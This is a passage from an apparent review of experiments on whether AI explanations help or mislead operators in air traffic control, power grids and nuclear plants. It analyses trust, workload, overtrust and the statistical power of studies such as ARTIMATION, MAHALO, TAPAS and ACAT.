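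The case for harm therefore rests on complacency, which researchers can measure in three ways. They can use a questionnaire to find out whether people felt they could leave the aid unsupervised. They can record behaviour, such as how many wrong forecasts people accepted or how rarely they looked at the aircraft's speed. They can also look for brain activity that suggests a drop in attention, although the rise in cognitive load makes this hard to interpret. The summary lists all three kinds of data but doesn't link complacency to any of them. Only the behavioural measures would show directly that people missed errors they could have caught.

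Even a count of how many wrong forecasts people accepted would have been based on few cases. If half of the forecasts were wrong, the experiment contained about 33 wrong forecasts, or fewer than three per person. An even split would give about 17 with an explanation and 17 without. If people accepted 70 per cent of the wrong forecasts with an explanation and 50 per cent of those without, the standard error of that 20-point gap would be about 16 points, so chance could easily produce it.

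The backgrounds of the 12 people also matter. The 2023 summary calls them participants, while Fennedy and colleagues call them controllers. An experienced tower controller has watched thousands of aircraft turn off the runway and may not need a model to recognise one coming in fast. A trainee, or a controller who works en-route traffic, has much less experience to compare the model's reasons with.

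### More trust, but no better understanding

Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers in the experiment preferred the black-box condition. They also say there was no evidence from the experiment that the explanations were easier to understand or that they answered controllers' specific questions.

A person can trust a system more when it explains its forecasts and still prefer the version without explanations. The extra cognitive load would explain this preference, for example when a controller has an aircraft a minute from touchdown.

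The second finding is more troubling if it holds up, because trust that rises without better understanding looks like persuasion. However, an experiment with 12 participants would probably have missed a small improvement in understanding, so the failure to find one is weak evidence that there was none.

Fennedy and colleagues respond to the preference for no explanation by arguing that researchers had designed explanations from their own intuition and shown them to controllers only at the end. They therefore started earlier in their own study, by asking eight licensed controllers when they would want an explanation at all.

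### Take-off delays and three ways to explain them

The second study came from ARTIMATION, a project under SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. In *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the project's Shahina Begum says its approach is to make AI "more acceptable, by making it more explainable". People who accept a system may still fail to notice when it is wrong.

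Take-off forecasts matter to the people who balance flight numbers against each sector's capacity, because several flights that leave 20 minutes late may all reach a sector when it is already full. According to CORDIS, the team built its delay model on real data from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, but used synthetic data for its work on conflicts between aircraft.

Controllers saw the model's forecasts explained with SHAP, LIME and DALEX. Fennedy and colleagues describe the display as using a red bar for each factor that lengthened the delay, a green bar for each that shortened it and a blue bar for the final forecast. Controllers preferred DALEX and judged it more usable than the other two, but they criticised all three for not conveying the factors' operational relevance.

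These results cannot show whether the explanations made wrong forecasts look credible. Controllers compared explanations only with each other, and without a comparison to forecasts that had no explanation, a change in trust could not be measured. Their preferences and complaints also do not distinguish right forecasts from wrong ones. The model worked from real data, so it must have been wrong about some flights, but controllers choosing the clearest chart had no reason to look for those errors.

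The preference for DALEX also does not show that it described the model better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Enhancing Transparency in Decision Support Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes a delay model of this kind, notes that attribution methods often produce inconsistent results and that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate them. If two tools rank different factors highest for the same flight, a controller who relies on the ranking will check different things depending on which tool the airport bought.

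### What makes a factor operationally relevant

The complaint about relevance is more useful than the ranking, because it would apply to almost any attribution display. A model may use any input that improves its forecasts on average, but a controller wants to know about things happening at the airport, preferably ones that someone can check or act on.

An invented example shows how a faithful attribution can disappoint on this score. A model's average forecast is 8 minutes, and for this flight it predicts 20. The attribution contains five inputs:

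| Input | Effect on the forecast (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Airline | +4 |
| Average taxi time in the last 15 minutes | +3 |
| Departures in the last half-hour | +3 |
| Aircraft waiting to take off | +3 |
| Hour of the day | −1 |

The display lists the airline first, although the controller can neither change the airline nor check how it affects this delay. Three of the other inputs reflect congestion and together add 9 minutes, more than twice as much as the airline. Each ranks below the airline because the model's designers happened to measure congestion in three ways, and the attribution divides its effect among them. Grouping these inputs would put "congestion, plus 9" first without changing the model or its forecast, and the controller could look out of the window at the queue.

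A display limited to three factors, like the one in the runway-exit experiment, makes this worse, because it would show the airline and only two of the three congestion inputs. If the count of waiting aircraft is out of date, it may be the input left out, and the controller would never see it.

Grouping inputs into factors that any controller recognises makes an explanation easier to check, but also easier to believe without checking. "Airline, plus 4" at least leaves the controller unsatisfied. Designers who respond to the complaint by choosing more meaningful factors could therefore raise trust in wrong forecasts as well as right ones. Nobody has tested this on delay forecasts.

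A rule could also replace the list. The same thesis presents iXGB, a method that produces decision rules and counterfactuals (changes that would have led to a different forecast) for a widely used type of model. A rule such as "more than ten aircraft waiting and the inbound flight over 15 minutes late" gives a controller two conditions to check.

### A test large enough to settle it

So far, the evidence that explanations make wrong air traffic forecasts look credible comes from one small experiment whose main result concerns perceived transparency. The delay study explains why controllers may find attributions unhelpful, but it doesn't show whether attributions mislead them. The runway-exit result is still worth taking seriously because it agrees with several of the larger laboratory experiments and tower controllers have so little time to check forecasts.

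Runway exits would suit a larger test. Airports record their landings, so researchers can replay real ones with the forecasts a real model made. Participants would then see the model's actual errors, including any pattern in them, rather than the randomly chosen errors in Spillner and colleagues' student task.

One group of controllers would see the forecast alone, and a second would see it with its three main factors. A third group should see factors from a different landing, to test whether the content of the explanation matters. A fourth group could see a probability. The main measure should be what controllers do about the next arrival, such as slowing it down or preparing to send it around. Eye tracking would show whether they looked at the first aircraft's speed before deciding.

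The number of wrong forecasts determines how large the test has to be. If controllers accept 50 per cent of wrong forecasts without an explanation and 65 per cent with one, researchers need about 170 judgements of wrong forecasts for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is five times as many as the whole runway-exit experiment could have contained if half its forecasts were wrong. If each controller judges six wrong forecasts, the test needs 29 controllers for each display. Because some people accept far more forecasts than others, the number needed could easily double to nearly 60. It would fall if every controller used every display, since researchers could then compare each controller's judgements across displays.

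Such a test could use a model with an ordinary error rate. At Atlanta's rate of 11 to 14 per cent, about 50 landings would include six wrong forecasts. At one landing every two minutes, that would take an hour and forty minutes. Errors would then be about as rare as in service, and controllers would see a long run of good forecasts before most of the bad ones.

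## Air traffic controllers and explained solutions to aircraft conflicts

In air traffic control, a conflict is a forecast that two aircraft will come too close, usually within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Software detects conflicts by extending each aircraft's route a few minutes ahead. Newer software also issues advisories, which propose solutions such as changing one aircraft's course or height.

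The forecast is uncertain. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 80 nautical miles in ten minutes, so if its course is two degrees off the one the software assumed, it ends up almost 3 miles from the forecast position. Controllers allow for this by aiming for more than the minimum distance, and some prefer a wider margin than others.

Three projects in the European SESAR programme, ARTIMATION, MAHALO and TAPAS, had controllers work with AI-generated solutions to aircraft conflicts, with explanations. All three recorded what controllers thought of the advice, and MAHALO also recorded what they did with it. None measured how often controllers accepted an unsafe solution.

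### A plain solution, a heat map and a storyboard

ARTIMATION used a genetic algorithm to solve the conflicts. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of routes, scores each one, keeps mostly the best, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. The score depends on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft have to fly and how many instructions the controller has to give.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, presented the algorithm's winning solution in three ways. The plain display (the "black-box" condition) showed only that solution. The heat map added the other routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. The storyboard showed the solution as a series of pictures, sometimes with a less efficient alternative. It also showed what controllers would have to do if they did not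 act at once.

Twenty-one people took part at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. For each conflict, they watched 45 seconds of simulated traffic, studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. They saw each display with three conflicts, the first for practice.

Participants rated the plain solution more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001), and understood it better than the storyboard (p = 0.030). Their trust did not differ significantly between the displays. In interviews afterwards, all the experts preferred the plain solution. Of the ten students, six favoured it for future use, three favoured the heat map and one favoured the storyboard.

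*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the first nine experts' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Plain solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution easy to understand, simple conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution easy to understand, hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
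| Felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| Liked the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

These experts felt slightly more confident with the heat map but wanted it less. The gap in confidence totals three rating points across nine people, so it may mean nothing. The 2024 paper reprints nearly all these averages without mentioning that they come from nine people, so a reader could easily take them for the results of all 21.

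The experts preferred the plain solution mainly because controllers have so little time. One remarked that "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". They also complained that the heat map's coloured areas hid information on the radar screen and that red, in a control room, means a situation needing immediate action. These two faults are specific to this heat map, and a cleaner one might have done better.

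Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary. They recommend leaving them out when a controller has to decide very quickly, and using them for training, reviewing unexpected behaviour and checking a system before it enters service. This is reasonable advice about what controllers will tolerate, but the paper does not report how good their decisions were, so it does not show that they decide better without explanations.

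### Two papers on the same 21 people

Cartocci and colleagues used recordings of brain activity to compare the plain solution with the heat map, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. The heat map lowered mental workload, and people were more willing to use the tool when it included the heat map.

Both papers almost certainly describe the same people. Each has 21 participants at ENAC, with experts aged 34 to 51 (three of them women) and students aged 20 to 26 (four women). The abstract of the 2024 paper lists ten experts and 11 students, but its methods section lists 11 experts and ten students, as do Cartocci and colleagues. A joint summary of ARTIMATION and MAHALO, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), also lists 11 experts and ten students, so the abstract seems to have swapped the numbers.

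The workload result is compatible with a preference for the plain solution. Cartocci and colleagues measured workload by dividing the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which tend to grow with mental effort, by that of alpha waves further back, which tend to shrink. This ratio was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), perhaps because the green and red areas saved people from imagining the alternatives. But they had only one conflict to think about and up to a minute to look at it, while the experts were worried about a live sector, where looking at a heat map takes time away from other aircraft.

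The effect was also small compared with the differences between people. The choice of display accounts for 1.6 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while about 90 per cent comes from some people having higher readings than others on both displays. The lower workload could mean that people checked less. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors, which could have shown whether this happened.

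The results on willingness to use are much harder to reconcile. Cartocci and colleagues measured willingness by combining responses to two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking its interface. They found higher scores with the heat map (p = 0.048). Hurter and colleagues combined the same two statements, called the result acceptability, and found higher scores for the plain solution. Cartocci and colleagues left out the storyboard and analysed fewer conflicts, but people answered these questions once per display, so neither change should reverse the result.

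The ratings from the first nine experts make a reversal look unlikely. Across the two statements, they rated the plain solution at 3.50 and the heat map at 2.50. The other 12 participants would have had to rate the heat map an average of 0.75 points higher than the plain solution for the two displays to tie among all 21. Ten of those 12 were students, among whom Hurter and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays.

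At least one of the two papers probably has the direction of the effect wrong. The test that Cartocci and colleagues used can show that two sets of ratings differ without showing which is higher, so a swapped label could explain the contradiction, though this is only a guess. The project has published its data, so another researcher could quickly check the direction. Until someone does, the heat map's effect on willingness to use is unknown. The contradiction does not affect the workload finding or the experts' stated preference.

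Neither paper reports that the algorithm ever proposed an unsafe solution. Most controllers thought its solutions were good, even when they would have solved the conflict differently.

### Advice in the controller's own style

A controller may dislike good advice just because he or she would have solved the conflict differently. Researchers call the match between a system's solution and the controller's own *strategic conformance*. An earlier project, MUFASA, tested its effect by giving 16 controllers disguised replays of their own past solutions, presented as a computer's. The controllers accepted these more often, and responded to them faster, than advice that did not match their own solutions.

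MAHALO varied both the match and the explanation. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report that 34 working controllers took part. They analysed data from 32 of the controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, who averaged 21 and 16.5 years of experience respectively. Other project papers put the number of participants at 35 or 36.

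Each controller first solved 36 conflicts unaided. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The proposal followed the controller's own habits, followed the group's habits, or was optimised without regard to anyone's habits. The display showed the proposed heading as a line alone, as a line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or as a line with the diagram and a text explaining the solution and its target separation. Each controller faced each of two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of advice and display.

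Controllers could accept the proposed heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only those in Sweden could reject the advice and deal with the other aircraft. Westin and colleagues recorded these choices, the response time and how much the controller changed the separation. They also asked controllers to rate their agreement, their understanding, their workload and the advice's similarity to their own solution. According to CORDIS, the project's research question included trust, but trust was not one of the seven measures in the results.

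The type of advice affected agreement in three of the four tests, but different types came out on top.

| Simulation and angle between the aircraft | Advice with the most agreement | Average change to the separation (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134° | Depended on the display | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
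| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group | Largest for optimised |

The "personal" advice was not closely tailored to each controller, which may explain why Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice even if they value a match with their own solutions. Most controllers had solved the same conflict in different ways on different occasions, and each person's habits had to be worked out from only six solutions. When the display showed only a line, the Italians rated the optimised advice for the 68-degree conflict as *more* like their own solution than the personal advice (p = 0.005).

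The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, depending on the conflict. In Sweden it came after more than 90 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 miles. The controllers were judging different advice, so the Italian and Swedish results do not really contradict each other.

Westin and colleagues therefore split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.57 miles (p < 0.001). In Sweden, with the same conflict and display, the closer half changed it by 1.05 miles and the other half by 3.24 miles (p = 0.038).

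This is the best evidence in MAHALO that a close match matters, but the researchers chose the split after noticing a pattern in the data. Of the 84 possible comparisons (seven measures, four tests and three displays), 11 were significant, when chance would produce about four, and 10 of the 11 favoured the closer group. Together with MUFASA, this makes a fairly convincing case that controllers respond better to advice that resembles what they would have done.

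### No average effect of explanation

Averaged over the types of advice, responses did not differ significantly on any measure between the three displays, which gave different amounts of explanation. Responses to the displays with more explanation were mostly less favourable, but not significantly so.

Opposite effects can average out to zero. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with the group's advice rose as the display gave more information, while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell (p = 0.011 for the interaction). Westin and colleagues suggest that the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to compare the system's target separation with their own. For example, a controller who likes to keep aircraft 10 miles apart might accept a line on the screen without realising that it leads to a separation of 7.7 miles, but turn the aircraft a little further once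 she reads the figure in the text.

If this account is right, the explanation worked, because it gave her information she cared about and she acted on it. Westin and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, and that better understanding may well lower acceptance. But she was judging the advice by her own preference, and a separation of 7.7 miles is safe. MAHALO did not test whether the same display would help her notice an unsafe solution.

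The optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft between 6.6 and 10.7 miles apart, above the usual 5-mile minimum, and Westin and colleagues report no unsafe advice. The original plan for MAHALO included studying how explanation works when a system is running in a degraded mode, but the 2022 results don't cover this.

The project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), conclude that a system does not need to be transparent as long as it is doing the right thing. That is hard to use as a design rule, because controllers would have to know already that the system is right, and finding that out is their job. The guidelines also recommend giving the most explanation where the system and the controller disagree. This would save time but leave out cases in which both have overlooked the same aircraft.

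### Explaining in the moment and the day before

TAPAS studied when to explain, using two jobs that allow very different amounts of time. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe three-day simulations of each job with operational staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation service.

In the planning task, staff worked on the day before the flights. A system forecast which sectors would be more than 10 per cent over capacity and proposed delaying flights on the ground or limiting their altitude. A neural network made the decisions, and a separate decision tree, trained to imitate it, supplied the reasons for and against each delay. These reasons describe the tree, so they are faithful to the network only as far as the tree behaves like it.

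Planners found the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure, with too much detail about the algorithm's steps. They thought this detail would be more useful in training and certification. During planning, they wanted to know how a solution would affect each sector, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect, with the option to trace these effects to single flights.

For the tactical job, controllers handled live simulated traffic in two sectors above Madrid. The system forecast traffic ten minutes ahead and updated its proposals every 30 seconds. After the planning trial, the team chose not to build a separate explanation for this job. The screen listed the aircraft in conflict, the time left, the expected separation and a ranking of possible solutions. Controllers said they needed only a few of these items and would rather see one solution by default, with others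 available on request. They tended to accept a solution that worked even when they would have chosen another.

Valle and colleagues conclude that people need more explanation in training than in operation, and that good results build trust better than explanations do. Planners already trust CASA, a European algorithm that allocates delays automatically, because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works. TAPAS only partly supports the common advice to save explanations for planning. The planners had time to read explanations, but rarely looked at them again once they understood how the system worked.

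TAPAS is the only one of the three projects to report a failing system. In some tactical runs, the system malfunctioned while carrying out its own solutions, and the controller noticed and took over every time. This is somewhat reassuring, but Valle and colleagues do not report the number of controllers or runs or describe the malfunction, and they say they expected the result because the controllers were well trained. A system that visibly stops solving conflicts is also easier to catch than one that proposes a plausible turn into the path of a third aircraft. The trial did not compare displays with and without explanations, so its results do not show whether the explanations helped controllers catch the malfunctions.

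### When all the advice is sound

Acceptance, workload and willingness to use are sensible measures for a tool that controllers might reject, but they cannot reveal overtrust if the advice is always good. In that case, a controller who checks every solution carefully and one who never checks will both correctly accept the advice.

A display can score better in a trial and still be less safe, as a hypothetical example shows. Controllers see 100 safe solutions on each of two displays. With display A they check 60 against the radar and accept 90. With display B they check 20 and accept 98. Display B has the higher acceptance rate and probably the lower workload, and many people would prefer it. Now suppose that a few solutions are unsafe, that a check always reveals this and that controllers cannot tell which ones to check. They will miss 40 per cent of the unsafe solutions with display A and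 80 per cent with display B.

Relative self-reliance would show the difference, but it cannot be calculated in a trial without wrong advice because it measures how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Trust questionnaires do not show the difference either, because high trust is well calibrated when the system is always right.

Advice that matches a controller's style has a similar problem. In MUFASA and MAHALO, a better match counted as a success because it raised acceptance. But if a controller habitually turns the faster aircraft to the right and tends to forget about traffic joining from that side, a system that has learned her habits will propose the same turn and give her no reason to look again. In the student-dropout experiments by Spillner and colleagues, people spent the least time on the AI's output when it agreed with them.

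Hurter and colleagues report that some controllers in the ARTIMATION study worried that once they trusted the tool they would carry out its suggestions without checking them, and that they would lose their skills over time. Students more often mentioned that a differing solution made them doubt their own. Experts assumed their own solution was best and expected the system to improve on it, while students treated the two solutions as equally good. Wrong solutions would presumably have misled students more easily, but the study included none to test this.

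ARTIMATION's procedure would need little change to test this. Participants already drew the solution they would use after seeing the algorithm's, although neither paper reports how closely the drawings followed it. Researchers could make a few of the proposed solutions send an aircraft within 5 miles of a third one and count how many participants drew them anyway. They would only need to check whether each drawn route keeps the aircraft far enough apart, not decide which solution is best.

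### Small groups and unfamiliar displays

ARTIMATION could easily have missed a real effect on trust. If the change in trust between displays varies across people with a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the experiment, with 21 people, had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change of about 0.64 points. The change among the first nine experts was half that. MAHALO's two groups were smaller, and the researchers had to analyse them separately because the advice differed.

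New trials are no larger than earlier ones. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, describes a SESAR trial at ENAC in which eight licensed controllers used a conflict detector in three set-ups: alone, with advice from a system trained on real controllers' decisions, and with advice based on expert judgement. SESAR considered it too early to give even provisional results. The trial should add to the evidence on matching advice to controllers' own decisions, but the explanation does not vary between set-ups.

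Familiarity may explain part of the preference for plain solutions. Hurter and colleagues point out that the plain display resembled tools the experts had used for years, while the heat map and storyboard were new to them despite the training. Students, who had fewer habits to overcome, did not rate any display significantly more acceptable than another. A session of under two hours cannot show whether, after a month, experts would read a heat map at a glance or stop looking at it.

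MAHALO's controllers, by contrast, saw each of the two conflicts nine times in the main experiment, after solving each six times in the first phase. Even if they did not consciously recognise the traffic, they had probably worked out how to solve it, and explaining a familiar two-aircraft conflict adds little. In ARTIMATION, most participants thought AI solutions were not useful for conflicts between only two aircraft.

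### Explaining the traffic or the system

The projects also used "transparency" for different kinds of information given to controllers. Linköping University, a partner in MAHALO, labels its three displays "control", "domain transparency" and "solution transparency". The domain transparency display, a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, describes the traffic and would be just as useful to a controller working without AI. Only the text in the fullest display explained the AI's choice. TAPAS likewise used "transparency" for a list of facts about the conflict.

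Whether an explanation lets controllers check a solution affects what the results show about overtrust. A diagram of the traffic lets a controller check whether a proposed heading is safe, much as a drawn path through a maze lets a person check for walls. A reason such as "this solution needs the fewest orders" does not allow this check, because it can also be true of an unsafe solution. ARTIMATION's heat map allows only a partial check. It marks unsafe routes, but the algorithm works out where they are, so if it has the wrong course for an aircraft, the map may show a dangerous route in green.

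One small experiment measured understanding separately from approval. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning (2021) gave ten people increasingly detailed displays of how an algorithm chose new routes for aircraft, then asked questions about its decisions that had right and wrong answers. More detail improved both their answers and their sense of how well they understood. Participants did better on questions about the system's strategy when the display started with its goal, and predicted its decisions better when the display started with the constraints on each route. The traffic did not move, so participants could study the display without aircraft getting closer together.

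## Tests with power, nuclear and rail operators

Most tests of AI tools with power grid and railway operators assess whether the operators can use the tool and what they think of it. Nuclear researchers have varied how much licensed crews could see of an automated system's activity, but that automation controlled equipment and carried out procedures rather than making AI forecasts.

### What happens if a line fails

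A power grid should survive the sudden loss of any one line, transformer or generator. Contingency analysis simulates each loss in turn and lists the equipment that would exceed its limits. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts and can each carry 100. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry about 120. The analysis therefore reports a problem that the operator has to deal with before either line fails.

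Each result forecasts what would happen if a particular line failed. The line usually doesn't fail, so operators seldom see whether the forecast was right. But they can easily check a proposed remedy by entering it into a simulated copy of the grid and running the analysis again. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of verification, which works whether or not the AI gives reasons.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes how an operator handles a possible voltage drop. The loss of one line would cut the voltage at a substation to 80 per cent of its normal value, and under the manual the operator has 15 minutes to prevent that. The operator looks for nearby equipment that could support the voltage, finds none, and asks an idle power station to start. If the voltage would still be too low, the operator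 resorts to load shedding, cutting off some customers.

### One engineer's trial of ACAT

ACAT, a prototype from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, recommends fixes for these problems. Its algorithm compares the present state of the grid with states known to be stable and works out steps to reach a stable state. A neural network then checks whether the steps would cause new problems. The operator sees the steps as text on a large monitor and can follow, change or ignore them.

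*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial had only one participant, a research engineer who had worked for several power utilities and had control-room experience. He dealt with seven scenarios on a standard test grid, with and without ACAT, over three part-days in a replica control room. He had an operations manual throughout. A chest strap recorded his heartbeat, and after each scenario he rated his workload and his trust in either ACAT or the manual's procedures.

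In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every part of the questionnaire. His ratings in those scenarios averaged 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. In the first scenario, he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as the procedures', but these ratings of ACAT soon fell.

His objections help explain the fall. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. He said that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than carrying out a solution without it. ACAT also recommended load shedding too often and raising generation too rarely, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations, which operators commonly do. He completed all seven scenarios without cutting off any customers.

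Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that more transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should also improve the recommendations. Their trial did not vary transparency, so it can't show what effect an explanation would have had. Low trust seems the right response to a tool that keeps proposing to cut off customers unnecessarily, and an explanation that raised the operator's trust without improving the advice would have done harm.

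ACAT's effect on his speed is hard to judge because he solved each problem at least twice. He was slower with ACAT in four of six cases, leaving out a scenario that he solved from memory. In three of those, he used ACAT first, when the problem was new to him. In the fourth, he had already solved the problem without ACAT in about 8 minutes, then took 15 minutes with it because he kept checking the recommendation. He reported almost the same workload with and without ACAT. His heartbeat suggested more mental effort with ACAT in three scenarios and less in one, and the evidence from the other two was weaker or mixed.

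Two of the scenarios suggest where an explanation might help. In the hardest, the contingency analysis failed to reach a solution, so the operator could no longer use it to check a remedy. An explanation may be most useful when an operator has lost the usual means of verification, but a false one would also be hardest to detect then. In the other scenario, he found a complete remedy by simulation but left out one step on the live console because he was confident that he didn't need it, and some equipment stayed outside its limits. A note explaining the purpose of each step might have prevented that mistake, which had nothing to do with trust in AI.

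### A congestion tool and its eight users

GridOptions, which offers grid operators alternative plans for relieving congested lines, is in use at the Dutch grid operator TenneT. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it in the control room with its eight users, all senior operators. Operators first look at what congestion is forecast for the next day if nobody intervenes. They then compare several strategies, open a table showing the load on each line, and finally check which switches to change.

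All eight operators finished the 11 short tasks, although some needed help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their average trust score was 69.2 out of 100. The trust questionnaire covered confidence in AI decision tools in general, familiarity with them and willingness to use one daily, so the score is weak evidence of trust in GridOptions' forecasts. The operators differed in how much transparency they wanted.

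Only three of the eight participants rated the tool's usability and workload, and the researchers had picked two of those three because they had done well on the tasks. The usability score was 91.7 and the workload score was 0. The workload score probably reflects a quiet session with a familiar tool, and would be surprising on a day when several lines were close to their limits.

Viebahn and colleagues argue that comparing several options, instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation, reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. Their evaluation did not test that argument, because everyone used the same display and, as they acknowledge, none of the situations involved poor advice from the AI.

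Having several strategies to choose from also does not protect the operator against an error that affects them all. Near the start, the operator selects the day and the version of the grid data, and everything on the later screens depends on that selection. If the data are wrong, or are the wrong version, the operator can compare five strategies carefully and still solve the wrong problem. Many of the students in Morar's ramp-control experiment made this kind of mistake.

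### Warning the operator before the AI fails

An AI system could also warn operators when not to rely on it. Researchers from the French grid operator RTE and several partners developed this idea in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022). They designed a software agent that manages congestion and sends the operator an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions. An alarm is harder to overlook than a confidence figure beside each recommendation, which helps only if the operator notices that it is low. The alarm also gives a very short explanation by naming which of three areas of the grid has the problem.

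Marot and colleagues ran a competition, with about 100 entrants, in which software agents managed a simulated grid. No operators took part, and a simple formula represented the operator's attention. Each alarm used one unit of an agent's "attention budget", which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted as valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and scored highest at 35 minutes.

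The two best agents each got through 16 of 24 simulated weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. An alarm lost a third of its points if it named the wrong area. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. Random guessing would have been right about three times, but nine cases are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance. An operator who acted on these alarms would usually have looked at the wrong part of the grid, which is the same risk that the misplaced frames posed in the airport experiment.

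False alarms would also have been a problem. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day and kept the grid running for roughly 132 days in total, which makes about 83 alarms for eight blackouts. Some alarms that weren't followed by a blackout may have been justified, since an agent can be in real difficulty and still recover. But operators who repeatedly investigate alarms and find nothing to do are likely to investigate later ones less carefully.

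The budget limits the number of alarms, so an agent that has used it up cannot raise another, even if its confidence is very low. An operator who has come to rely on the alarms could easily take the absence of one as a sign that all is well.

A more capable agent's failures may also be harder to predict. Marot and colleagues attached the same alarm rule to a program that took no action and to one that took expert corrective action. The rule gave successful alarms in 21 of 24 scenarios for the passive program but in only 13 for the active one. A capable agent handles the obvious problems, and the ones it still fails on tend to be sudden or complicated.

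Whether 35 minutes' notice is enough depends on the remedy. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a grid will fail at 15:00 and a power station needs 45 minutes to raise its output, the operator must decide by 14:15. If the alarm comes at 14:25, the operator can use only faster remedies, such as switching lines, and will spend some of the remaining time reading any explanation that comes with the alarm.

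### What nuclear crews can see

Nuclear researchers mostly use "transparency" for displays that let operators see what automation is doing. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls this "seeing-into" transparency. It contrasts this with the nearly opposite "seeing-through" transparency, in which a machine works so smoothly that its user hardly notices it, as with a remote-controlled arm that feels like one's own. The report's example of seeing-through design going badly wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Its developers had deliberately kept an automatic flight-control function out of the pilots' view.

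Seeing what automation does also differs from being told why. For example, a pump in a power plant may not start because an interlock, a safety device, blocks it whenever a certain valve is closed. A display of the active interlock shows the crew what is stopping the pump. An explanation would add that the valve is closed and that the pump would overheat without a flow of water. A trained crew can usually supply that reason once they see the interlock, because engineers wrote its rule and the crew have learned it. Nobody wrote the rules inside a machine-learning forecaster, so an operator who sees only its output cannot work out the reason in the same way.

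Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments in which licensed crews operated full-scale simulators of nuclear plants. In two of them, the displays showed the activity of component-level automation, such as interlocks, controllers and protection systems, and greater transparency improved the crews' performance as expected. In the other, the automation took over the plant's operating procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the expected benefits did not appear.

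That negative result is more relevant to AI, because a system that recommends or carries out a plan is more like automated procedures than an interlock. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. The experiments do not show why the benefit disappeared, because both the kind of automation and the display changed. Crews may use information on a separate screen less than information beside the component they are watching.

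Later authors have sometimes treated these findings as more uniform than they are. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which reports the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, cites the nuclear work among studies in which experts generally performed better with transparency. That is true of two of the three nuclear experiments. The same paper notes that experts in realistic studies often supervise automation and step in when necessary, rather than judge one recommendation after another. Such studies therefore seldom produce the counts of accepted and rejected advice that would reveal over-reliance.

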